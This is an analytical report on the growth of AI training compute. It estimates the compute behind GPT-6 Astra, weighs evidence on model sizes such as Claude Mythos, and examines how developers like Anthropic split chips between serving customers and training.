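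In 2024, packaging and memory limited the production of AI chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, has to package each processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor working. Making the processors was less of a problem, since 2 million H100s would take only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chip. Based on plans for packaging and memory, Epoch AI expected AI chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year.

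It also expected new chips to become 44% faster each year. Multiplying the two rates implies that the computing power produced would grow 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. Actual growth since 2024 has been about 2.5 times a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. TSMC made only 1 to 2 million H100s in all of 2024.

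Production of high-bandwidth memory has been harder to expand. In 2024, manufacturers had already sold nearly all they could make until 2026. Much of that year's increase came from converting production lines that had made ordinary computer memory, which shifts the shortage to buyers of ordinary memory. Forecasts for later growth were 45% to 60% a year, well below the 2.5-fold growth in computing power. Either memory production has grown faster than forecast, or manufacturers now sell more computing power with each unit of memory. Memory supply has not stopped computing power from growing so far, but it could still slow that growth.

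Even growth of 2.5 times a year is only half the long-term rate for the largest training runs. Runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a time if they last longer or use a larger share of the chips, but neither their length nor their share can increase indefinitely.

### Text and synthetic data

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text without duplicates, over 30 times the 15 trillion in the largest known training datasets. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters. By the 6ND rule, the training run would take about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grows fourfold a year from 2024, runs would reach that size around 2029. *Slowdown After 2028* also projects that natural text will run out around then.

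Images and video could add to the supply of training data. The internet has roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image or second is worth 22 tokens, together they add about 440 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the text. But Epoch AI considered anything from 2 to 290 tokens per image or second plausible, and nobody knows how much video would improve a model's reasoning. Filtering reduces the supply, and it removed about 85% of the text collected for FineWeb, a web dataset. Developers can offset part of the loss by training on the remaining text several times.

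The estimate above assumes 20 tokens per parameter, so overtraining brings the data limit closer. With D tokens of text and r tokens per active parameter, the largest run without repeats is:

C = 6 × D²/r

At Llama 3 70B's ratio of 214 tokens per parameter, the web's 500 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of only 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute-optimal figure. The model in the 10-GW example trains on 500 tokens per active parameter and would need four times as much text as Epoch AI estimates the web contains.

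Synthetic data could make up the difference, but generating it takes compute. Suppose a developer wants to train a new model with ten times the compute used for its current one, and has the current model write the training text, reasoning at length to improve it. Epoch AI's earlier research suggested that reasoning for ten times as long improves a model's output about as much as training it with ten times the compute.

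Under the Chinchilla rule, the new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters as the old one. If the new model has N parameters, the old one has N/3.2 and normally uses 2N/3.2 FLOP to generate each token. Ten times that is about 6N FLOP, which is also the compute needed to train the new model on one token. Generating synthetic data before training would therefore roughly double the total compute for the run.

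Synthetic data works best in fields such as programming and mathematics, where software can reject wrong answers. In other fields, errors may go unnoticed, and models that train mostly on other models' output may get worse. Epoch AI judged the evidence too mixed to include synthetic data in its 2030 estimate. Developers have since moved more of their training to reinforcement learning, which doesn't depend on web text. If they can find enough suitable tasks, a shortage of web text would limit pre-training first and total training compute only later.

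### Communication delay

A training run can also be too large to finish in time, however many chips the developer has. A model processes each batch one layer at a time, and every layer adds a small delay while chips exchange results. The next batch can't begin until the parameters are updated. More chips allow larger batches, but beyond a certain size, larger batches hardly reduce the number of updates needed.

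Epoch AI calculated the limit for chips in the same server, where the delay is about 120 microseconds per layer for each batch. With batches of 60 million tokens, the largest model a developer could train in nine months has 700 trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model needs 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 230 million batches. That leaves a tenth of a second for each batch, enough for about 850 layers. The run would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

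In practice, the chips are spread across many servers, which raises the delay to about 400 microseconds and lowers the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. This is still 35 times the size of the run Epoch AI considered possible by 2030.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) found that, with H100s and the methods of the time, moving data between chips lowers utilization in runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP and makes runs above 10³¹ FLOP infeasible. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would therefore be possible but would waste some of the chips' capacity. Faster networks or methods that allow much larger batches would raise both thresholds.

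### How long a run can usefully last

Developers have also increased training compute by running their chips for longer. Epoch AI finds that the training time of the largest language models has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a very long run produces a worse model than a shorter one that starts later and finishes on the same date. Starting earlier gives a developer more time to train, but it has to use the chips and methods available at the start. Epoch AI estimates that each year, better methods triple what a given amount of compute can achieve, and chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. Each year of delay therefore makes a month of training g = 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 times as productive.

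For a run of d years on a fixed budget for chips, the result is proportional to d/gᵈ. This is highest when d = 1/ln(g), which is 0.715 years (8.6 months). Epoch AI gives the same figure, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

| Length of run | Result compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

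The best length for a training run is nine months, though a 12-month run is only slightly worse. A two-year run would achieve less than a three-month run that finished on the same day.

The calculation assumes steady progress and a developer that can't switch methods partway through a training run. Faster progress shortens the best length for a run. That length falls to about 8 months under the latest estimate for chips, which is a 1.49-fold improvement per year since 2023.

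If run length keeps growing at the same rate, it will reach the limit around May 2027, though the 90% interval is August 2025 to September 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, the compute used in the largest ones would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, if everything else stayed the same. Developers could compensate by adding chips faster, but that would require more data centers, which already take years to build.

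### The nearest limit

Construction time now looks like the nearest physical limit on how fast the largest runs can grow. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to have meaningfully more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The next large increases would come in November 2027, when a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would have 3.5 million H100-equivalents, and in January 2028, when Hyperion would have 3.7 million. Starting from Colossus 2's 1.5 million in November 2026, the largest site's capacity would double about every 11 months through January 2028, compared with every seven months since 2024. If a site takes two years to build, a project that begins in December 2026 will open around the end of 2028, so more money can do little to raise the capacity of single sites before then.

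Before the new sites open, developers can still enlarge their training runs by using more of each existing site or by linking several sites. Either method can raise training compute substantially, but only until the developer has used up the spare capacity.

The limit on duration is likely to arrive at about the same time. Capacity at the largest sites has grown 3.3-fold a year and run length 1.4-fold, which multiply to 4.6-fold, close to the long-term growth of training compute. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow only 3.3-fold a year, which is still faster than the growth in chip production. To keep growing at that rate, the largest sites will need an ever larger share of the world's new chips.

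## The larger training runs of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it said came from its largest training run. OpenAI almost certainly used more compute for Astra than for GPT-4.5, so the drop in compute with GPT-5 was temporary. Astra's run was probably also larger than that of xAI's Grok 4, the largest run with a public compute estimate, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough to confirm this.

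It is harder to tell whether models have grown too, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the size of its leading models. New server racks have made it much cheaper to serve a model with many total parameters, provided each token uses only a small share of them, so total size can rise again while the cost per token stays low.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI told reporters that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said it was the company's first run to use that many. Asked about Astra's size and architecture, and whether OpenAI had pre-trained a new model for it, he said the company was not discussing internal details. OpenAI's launch post,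 *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but gives no figures for parameters, tokens or FLOP.

Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said at a briefing that the company had used the 100,000 GPUs for pre-training, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Reinforcement learning would then add more compute, using an unknown number of chips.

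Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that the hardware was Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, which comes in racks of 72 GPUs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) gives the figure as 100,000 GPUs in its headline but 100,000 server racks in its text. The figure in the text can't be right, because each rack uses about 140 kilowatts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), so 100,000 racks would draw 14 GW, 17 times the IT power of the whole Abilene site in November 2026. A run on 100,000 GPUs needs about 1,400 racks and 195 MW, a little less than a quarter of the site's IT power.

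It is also unclear what OpenAI counts as part of the run. Brockman said that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment". That work could include post-training as well as testing and experiments outside the final run. According to Axios, Astra was also the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising training. Those models also use inference compute, and OpenAI has not said whether they ran on the same GPUs.

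### An estimate of Astra's compute

Without a parameter or token count, the only way to estimate the compute of Astra's pre-training is from the hardware, and OpenAI has disclosed only a minimum number of chips. A central estimate needs the following assumptions:

- OpenAI used 100,000 GPUs throughout the run.
- Each GPU has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the Grace Blackwell rate for 16-bit arithmetic.
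- Utilization was 35%. Epoch AI assumes 30% for a future cluster of the same chips. For GPT-4, leaked data cited by Transformer point to about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days, which matches Epoch AI's compute estimate if utilization was about a third.
- The run lasted 90 days, about as long as GPT-4's.

The result is 100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400 = 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 32 times GPT-4's estimated compute.

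OpenAI may have done much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. Epoch AI's 10-GW example implies about 5.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per GPU of this type, close to the 8-bit rate. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the assumptions.

| Length of run | Utilization | Compute in 16-bit (FLOP) | Compute in 8-bit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25% | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
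| 90 days | 35% | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 120 days | 35% | 9.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |
| 150 days | 40% | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |

The length of the run matters most, and the evidence for it is poor. Infobae reports 90 to 120 days without giving a source. Its cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion is not independent evidence, because it multiplies the same GPU count and run length by a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. *GPT-6*, a page on LifeArchitect.ai, guesses that pre-training ran from about January to July 2026. Six months at 35% utilization would give 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, but developers often stop and restart long runs, so the chips may have spent much less than six months training.

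Weeks after Astra's release, Epoch AI's summary of its data still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 35% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs would take 66 days to match that. Astra's training run therefore used more compute than Grok 4's if it lasted nearly as long as GPT-4's. A run of a month or two could have used less, and the estimate for Grok 4 is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

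Hardware for a run of this size already existed at the end of 2025. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest site could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size each month, also in 16-bit arithmetic. The central estimate for Astra is equivalent to about 11 such runs a month, roughly half that site's capacity. Other companies could therefore have completed a larger training run than Astra's without announcing it.

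Even so, the record for known training compute has risen slowly. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 3 in February 2025, they would have reached about 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, 12 times Grok 3's compute. The central estimate for Astra is 1.5 times Grok 3's compute, and the highest figure in the table is less than six times. Unless a developer has kept a much larger run secret, the largest runs have fallen behind the trend since early 2025.

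OpenAI's growth looks different because it started from a lower level. From GPT-4 to Astra, its training compute grew about 2.7-fold a year by the central estimate, and more than half of the total increase probably came after GPT-4.5. OpenAI has kept its numbering, but the numbers no longer indicate compute. Under the old pattern of a hundredfold increase for each whole-numbered generation, GPT-6 would have used about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4.

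### Claude Mythos and the meaning of prices

The best-known evidence that models grew in 2026 is the price of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In April, Anthropic gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in a new tier above Opus, which had been Anthropic's most capable line. Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Claude Opus 4.6, which suggested that it was a much larger model.

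| Model | Released | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $75 | $150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | from November 2025 | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | $25 | $125 |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | late 2026 | $8 | $40 |

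The Opus price dates from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025). Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has stricter safeguards. Anthropic told customers to expect Mythos 5 to be "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than, Mythos Preview in most cases", at a 60% lower price. The next version was cheaper still and up to 30% faster, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

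The price fell 60% in about two months with no loss of capability, which shows that price is only loosely tied to model size. Anthropic may have replaced Mythos Preview with a smaller model, moved it to more efficient hardware, or accepted a lower profit on each token, and customers would see the same price in all three cases.

A change in profit margins alone can hide a large difference in model size. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that the cost of serving customers fell from 88% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 to 15% a year later. Anyone who used the older margin to estimate the later costs from prices would have overestimated them by a factor of about six. Anthropic also told investors that demand exceeds its available compute, and a company in that position can charge more simply to limit use.

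OpenAI trained Astra in a larger run than GPT-4.5, but charges a third as much for it per output token and less than a seventh as much per input token. Astra may be far smaller in active parameters, but the 18 months of improvements in chips and software between the two releases could also have lowered the price.

Output speed is no better as a guide to model size. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* measured 39 output tokens per second, slower than the 60 to 150 that Erdil recorded for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which fits a larger model. But OpenAI also sells an Ultrafast mode of Astra that generates tokens up to eight times as fast as the standard mode (Harris, 2026, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*). Under the square-root rule for dense models, an eightfold increase in speed would lower the estimated size by a factor of 64.

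Mythos could still be larger than Opus. Anthropic could have paid for a bigger run, since Tom's Hardware estimates that it spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A run the size of the central estimate for Astra would cost roughly a tenth of that at Infobae's prices. But these spending figures don't show how many parameters Mythos has.

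### Total and active parameters

A model's size can mean its total parameters or its active parameters, and in recent mixture-of-experts models the total is much larger. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 is one of the few recent models for which both figures are public. *MAI-1*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website, lists 1 trillion total parameters, of which 35 billion (3.5%) are active. The model uses eight of its 512 experts for each token. The active share is higher than 8 in 512 because parts outside the experts, such as attention, process every token.

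Its pre-training used 30 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule gives the same figure for Llama 3 70B, a dense model that Meta trained on half as many tokens.

| | Llama 3 70B | MAI-Thinking-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 70 billion | 1 trillion |
| Active parameters | 70 billion | 35 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 15 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Pre-training compute (FLOP) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
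| Compute per token served (FLOP) | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 214 | 857 |
| Training tokens per total parameter | 214 | 30 |

Microsoft's model has 14 times as many total parameters as Meta's but half as many active parameters. It looks heavily overtrained when measured by training tokens per active parameter, and close to the Chinchilla rule when measured by tokens per total parameter. DeepMind fitted that rule to dense models, so neither ratio shows whether the design is compute-optimal. The argument about lifetime costs still applies, because the compute for each token served depends on active parameters. A developer whose model is heavily used therefore has a reason to keep the active count low, but much less reason to limit the total.

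Total parameters take up memory, which until recently limited how many a model could have. At each layer, a mixture-of-experts model sends a token to a few experts, and the next token may need different ones. Every expert therefore has to be in memory on chips that can exchange data quickly. In Nvidia's older servers, fast links connect only eight chips. If a model is too big for one server, its tokens have to cross a slower network between servers at every layer, which makes generation slower and more expensive.

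The newer racks connect 72 chips with fast links. Some of their memory has to hold the records of users' contexts. If parameters fill half of the memory and each takes 8 bits, the limits are roughly:

| System | Chips | Memory | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 0.64 terabytes | 0.3 trillion |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 | 14 terabytes | 7 trillion |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 | 20 terabytes | 10 trillion |

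A provider can get around these limits by storing parameters in 4 bits or spreading a model over two servers. But at 8 bits, MAI-Thinking-1 would not fit in one H100 server, and it takes up only about 7% of a GB200 rack.

A large rack also makes it easier to use the chips efficiently. With 8 of 512 experts active, each expert receives on average one token in 64. An H100 needs about 300 tokens per expert to work efficiently, so the whole batch needs about 19,000 requests. The eight-chip server would then have only 33 megabytes of memory per request, even if the parameters took up none of it. A GB200 rack would have about 730 megabytes per request, so it can come much closer to the efficient batch size.

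In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nesov concludes from this kind of reasoning that the largest models will probably grow to fill the available memory. He argues that most of the cost of serving comes from active parameters and the records of context, so developers save little by keeping the total parameter count much lower than the hardware allows. This is a good explanation of why a developer could now afford a larger model, but weaker evidence that one exists, because it assumes that developers solve the engineering problems and that the extra parameters improve the model enough to justify the effort.

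The same figures help assess rumors that Mythos has ten trillion parameters. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, lists the parameter count and architecture among the things Anthropic has not disclosed, and no known measurement supports the number. A dense model of that size, trained at 20 tokens per parameter, would take 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 18 times the central estimate for Astra, so a dense version is very unlikely. A mixture-of-experts model with ten trillion total parameters is possible. With 3.5% of them active and 30 trillion training tokens, it would take only 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its parameters would fit in one of the newer racks. A model with two trillion parameters would also fit, and nothing Anthropic has published favors either size.

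Nor can anyone work out Astra's size from its compute. If the central estimate of 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP is right and all of it went to pre-training, the active parameters depend on how far OpenAI overtrained the model:

| Training tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla) | 2.4 trillion | 48 trillion |
| 214 (as for Llama 3 70B) | 730 billion | 160 trillion |
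| 857 (as for MAI-Thinking-1) | 360 billion | 310 trillion |

The case in the last row would need more than half of the text that Epoch AI estimates the indexed web contains, or a smaller dataset repeated many times. The range is almost sevenfold before allowing for error in the compute estimate, and the total parameter count could be many times the active count.

### Evidence that models have not grown

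A spring 2026 study by the research firm Omdia, summarized in BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as "small" models scale up* (2026), found that the parameter counts of frontier models increased more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021, but had since grown by only about 5% a year, or about 28% over five years.

Alexander Harrowell, an analyst at Omdia, attributes much of the slowdown to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. A model that can run a program or search a database doesn't have to do that work with its own parameters, and the ordinary processors that run such software are cheaper than GPUs. In the same period, the size of model that people call small grew from about 100 million parameters to between 7 and 14 billion.

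Omdia published its study in May, before Astra came out. More importantly, outsiders can count only the model sizes that developers publish or others estimate, and there are few of either for the leading closed models. An average since 2021 can also hide large changes in both directions. Erdil estimates that the best models shrank ninefold between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If they had since grown back, Omdia's annual figure would look much the same. The study is reasonable evidence that no known model is vastly larger than those of 2021 to 2023, but it can't show that Astra and Mythos are no larger than their predecessors.

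Cheaper models that come close to the flagships are another reason to doubt that size is rising across the market. When Fable 5 came out, it cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and led it by four points on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Behold Mythos!*. OpenAI's results for Astra also include several Anthropic models and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model before Astra:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
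|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 | 63.1 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (programming) | 74.1% | 72.7% | 67.4% | 73.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96.0% | 94.6% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% | 26.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 v2 (research mathematics) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 64.6% | 22.4% | 52.6% | 30.0% |

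On the first three tests, Astra is at most 1.5 points ahead of Sol, and Opus 5 matches or beats Fable 5.1 on two of them. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, from its line of faster and cheaper models, scored 73.8% on DeepSWE, almost the same as Astra. The gaps are much wider on the last three tests, where the tasks are harder or longer. Some of Astra's advantage may come from training on similar tasks, since OpenAI says it gave the model "targeted training for professional environments".

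OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. Business Today reports that Anthropic still recommends Opus 5.5 for everyday coding and knowledge work, and Fable and Mythos for more demanding technical tasks. Neither company gives the size or training compute of these later versions.

For many customers, the flagship model is not worth the extra price over a cheaper one. This limits how much a developer can earn directly from a very large model, but the developer can still use it to solve harder problems or to generate training data for the cheaper model. The largest training runs could therefore keep growing even if small models produce most tokens.

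### How the earlier forecasts turned out

Epoch AI was almost certainly correct when it forecast in September 2025 that OpenAI would probably train GPT-6 with more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI calls Astra's training run its largest. Even a 30-day run at 25% utilization would have used more compute than two of the three estimates for GPT-4.5. Exceeding the highest estimate, 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would have taken about 33 days at 35% utilization. It remains unclear whether OpenAI means largest by number of chips or by total FLOP.

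Epoch AI's reason is harder to check. It expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once the company had learned how to scale up post-training productively. Clark linked the 100,000 GPUs to pre-training, which suggests a larger pre-training run accounts for much of the increase. Post-training may have grown too, perhaps proportionally more, but OpenAI has not disclosed how it divided the compute.

It is not yet known whether Josh You was right to expect that nobody would complete a pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. At 35% utilization, Astra's pre-training would have reached that level after 132 days in 16-bit arithmetic or 66 days in 8-bit. Either is possible. Josh You also said, when the H100 was the standard chip, that such a run would need at least 200,000 GPUs. The peak speed of 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs is about that of 250,000 H100s.

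Erdil's first forecast, an 80% probability that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, can't be resolved either. GPT-4.5 arrived in the first half of 2025, when he expected that generation, and was very probably larger than GPT-4. But the forecast was about most models, and the developers of the main candidates have not published their sizes. GPT-5 came out later than he expected and probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which makes a smaller model likely but not certain. The new racks make it more plausible that the flagship models of 2026 exceed GPT-4's estimated 1.8 trillion total parameters. If they do, he would have been right that models would get larger but would have expected it too early. The answer could easily be different if the comparison used active parameters.

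He also forecast, with a probability of 60%, that the largest models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation, which run until about the first half of 2028. If the starting point was a model somewhat larger than GPT-4, tenfold growth would mean more than 18 trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, they would fill nearly all the memory of a GB300 rack and leave almost no room for users' contexts. There is no evidence of a model that large so far, and Omdia's count is consistent with slow growth. The forecast therefore looks likely to hold unless developers move to racks with much more memory or find an efficient way to spread one model over several racks.

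## How serving customers competes with training for chips

A developer has to divide its chips among serving customers, running experiments and training new models. A chip can't serve customers and train a model at the same time. But customers' payments help buy more chips, so serving more customers now can allow larger training runs later.

Anthropic's accounts, published in October 2026, show that serving paying customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of that year. Each dollar spent on serving earned enough revenue that the capacity it could later fund probably outweighed the capacity it took from training. But turning revenue into new capacity takes a year or more. In the meantime, Anthropic limited how much customers could use its models and rented extra chips at high prices.

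### How developers have divided their compute

Before those accounts came out, estimates of how Anthropic split its compute spending depended on press reports. Epoch AI used reports in The Information to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The Information reported the $4.1 billion as the cost of training models. Epoch AI calculated the inference figure from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which leaves 60% of revenue for the cost of serving customers. It called its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative because second-hand reports leave the accounting methods unclear.

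Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, contained the first filed figures. Tom's Hardware used it to estimate how Anthropic divided its compute in the first halves of 2025 and 2026. MiniMax and Z.ai had published comparable figures when they went public.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Serving customers | Serving share |
|---|---|---|---|
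| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Anthropic, 2025 (press reports) | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 (filed) | at least $1.20 billion | $1.02 billion | at most 44% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 (filed) | at least $5.93 billion | $2.38 billion | at most 27% |

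In the filed rows, R&D compute includes employees' use of Claude, and serving covers only paying customers. Free access to Claude cost up to another $640 million in the first half of 2026, which brings the share for serving all users to at most 34%. The 2026 figures are unaudited.

The filed figures broadly support the press reports. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Updated S-1* (2026), a minor outlet's summary of leaked drafts, puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $7.3 billion, compared with $6.8 billion in the press reports. The 40% margin is also plausible. Anthropic kept 12% of its revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2025 and 85% a year later. To reach 40% for all of 2025, it would have needed a margin of about 50% in the second half, which fits that rise.

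Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute spending rose by $6.6 billion. About a fifth of the increase went to serving paying customers, and more than 70% went to R&D and internal use. Revenue grew 14-fold over the same period, so serving many more customers did not stop Anthropic from expanding its research.

OpenAI has filed for a share sale only confidentially, and its figures still come from outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and, based on a projection, about $9 billion in 2025. For 2024, The Information reported $3 billion of compute to train models and $1 billion of amortization on research compute. Amortization is the part of a purchase that a company counts as a cost in one year. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI was spreading the purchase over two years, so it counted the full purchase as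 $2 billion. If OpenAI was spreading it over four years, the purchase would be $4 billion and the 2024 total would be $7 billion.

Denain and Wu found that less than a tenth of the $5 billion went to final training runs, and the share may still be small. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The 100,000 GPUs that OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-6 Astra have the peak speed of about 250,000 H100s. Using them for 90 days would take 15% of that stock for a quarter of the year, or just under 4% of its capacity over a full year. The run may have lasted longer, and reinforcement learning would add to the compute used, but OpenAI has also been adding chips. Experiments and other research probably compete with customers for far more chips than the final runs do.

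### A two-year example

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing capacity this year. Investors will pay for 100 units next year, and the developer will spend its income from customers on additional units. It plans to use half of next year's capacity for training. The table compares using 20 units to serve customers this year with using 60.

| Next year's units bought per serving unit | Units serving this year | Training this year | Capacity next year | Training next year | Training over both years |
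|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 80 | 110 | 55 | 135 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 130 | 65 | 105 |
| 3 | 20 | 80 | 160 | 80 | 160 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 280 | 140 | 180 |

When serving earns little, moving 40 units from training to serving customers cuts total training from 135 units to 105. When serving earns a lot, the same move raises the total from 160 to 180. In both cases, the developer trains less this year and more next year.

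Moving one unit of computing from training to serving customers reduces this year's training by one unit. If the income buys m units next year and the developer uses a share t of them for training, it gets back m × t units of training. Serving therefore increases total training when m × t is greater than 1. If half of next year's capacity goes to training, m must exceed 2. If m is calculated at this year's chip prices and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing next year, as in Epoch AI's latest estimate, the threshold falls to about 1.3.

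Anthropic's accounts give a rough value for m. After partner fees and marketing, Anthropic took in about $1.02 for each dollar it spent on serving in the first half of 2025, and about $5.50 a year later. If two-thirds of new capacity goes to R&D, as in 2026, m × t was about 0.7 in 2025 and 3.7 in 2026. By this measure, serving customers reduced Anthropic's total training in early 2025 and increased it in 2026.

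These are averages, and an additional chip might earn much less, especially if the developer has already served the customers who pay most. The income also has to cover salaries. More importantly, the example leaves out how training affects revenue. A developer that trains less this year may have a worse model next year, and then every chip serving customers earns less.

That effect helps explain why Anthropic used most of its compute for R&D and internal work even though serving customers was so profitable. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said the company could earn billions of dollars more in revenue if it stopped employees from using its models, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Anthropic presumably expects the internal work to be worth more than the revenue it gives up.

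Revenue also takes time to turn into new capacity. Anthropic links its high revenue per dollar of compute in 2026 to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so money it earns today may not add long-term capacity until late 2027 or 2028. Until new chips arrive, a developer has to make additional customers wait, serve them with capacity taken from research, or rent chips at short notice.

Customers also provide only part of the money. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in equity by September 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. That is more than four times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. Revenue helps persuade investors that new chips will pay for themselves. Financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

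### The risk of ordering chips early

Developers order capacity so far ahead that they have to guess how many customers they will have. Rao said that very small changes in weekly or monthly growth lead to very different outcomes, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO reveals the compute gamble that could sink any AI company* (2026). If use grows by 10% a month, it rises 5.6-fold in 18 months, compared with 7.7-fold at 12%. A developer that planned for 10% growth and got 12% would then have 28% less capacity than it needed.

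Ordering too much compute is also dangerous. Dario Amodei has said there is "no hedge on earth" against it, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that by November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About half falls due before the end of 2030. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) warned that the commitments would reduce its margins if demand slowed.

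Weak customer demand would at first free chips for larger training runs. Later it would limit training, because without the income it had expected, the developer would struggle to keep paying for those chips or to order new ones.

### Usage limits and shortages in 2026

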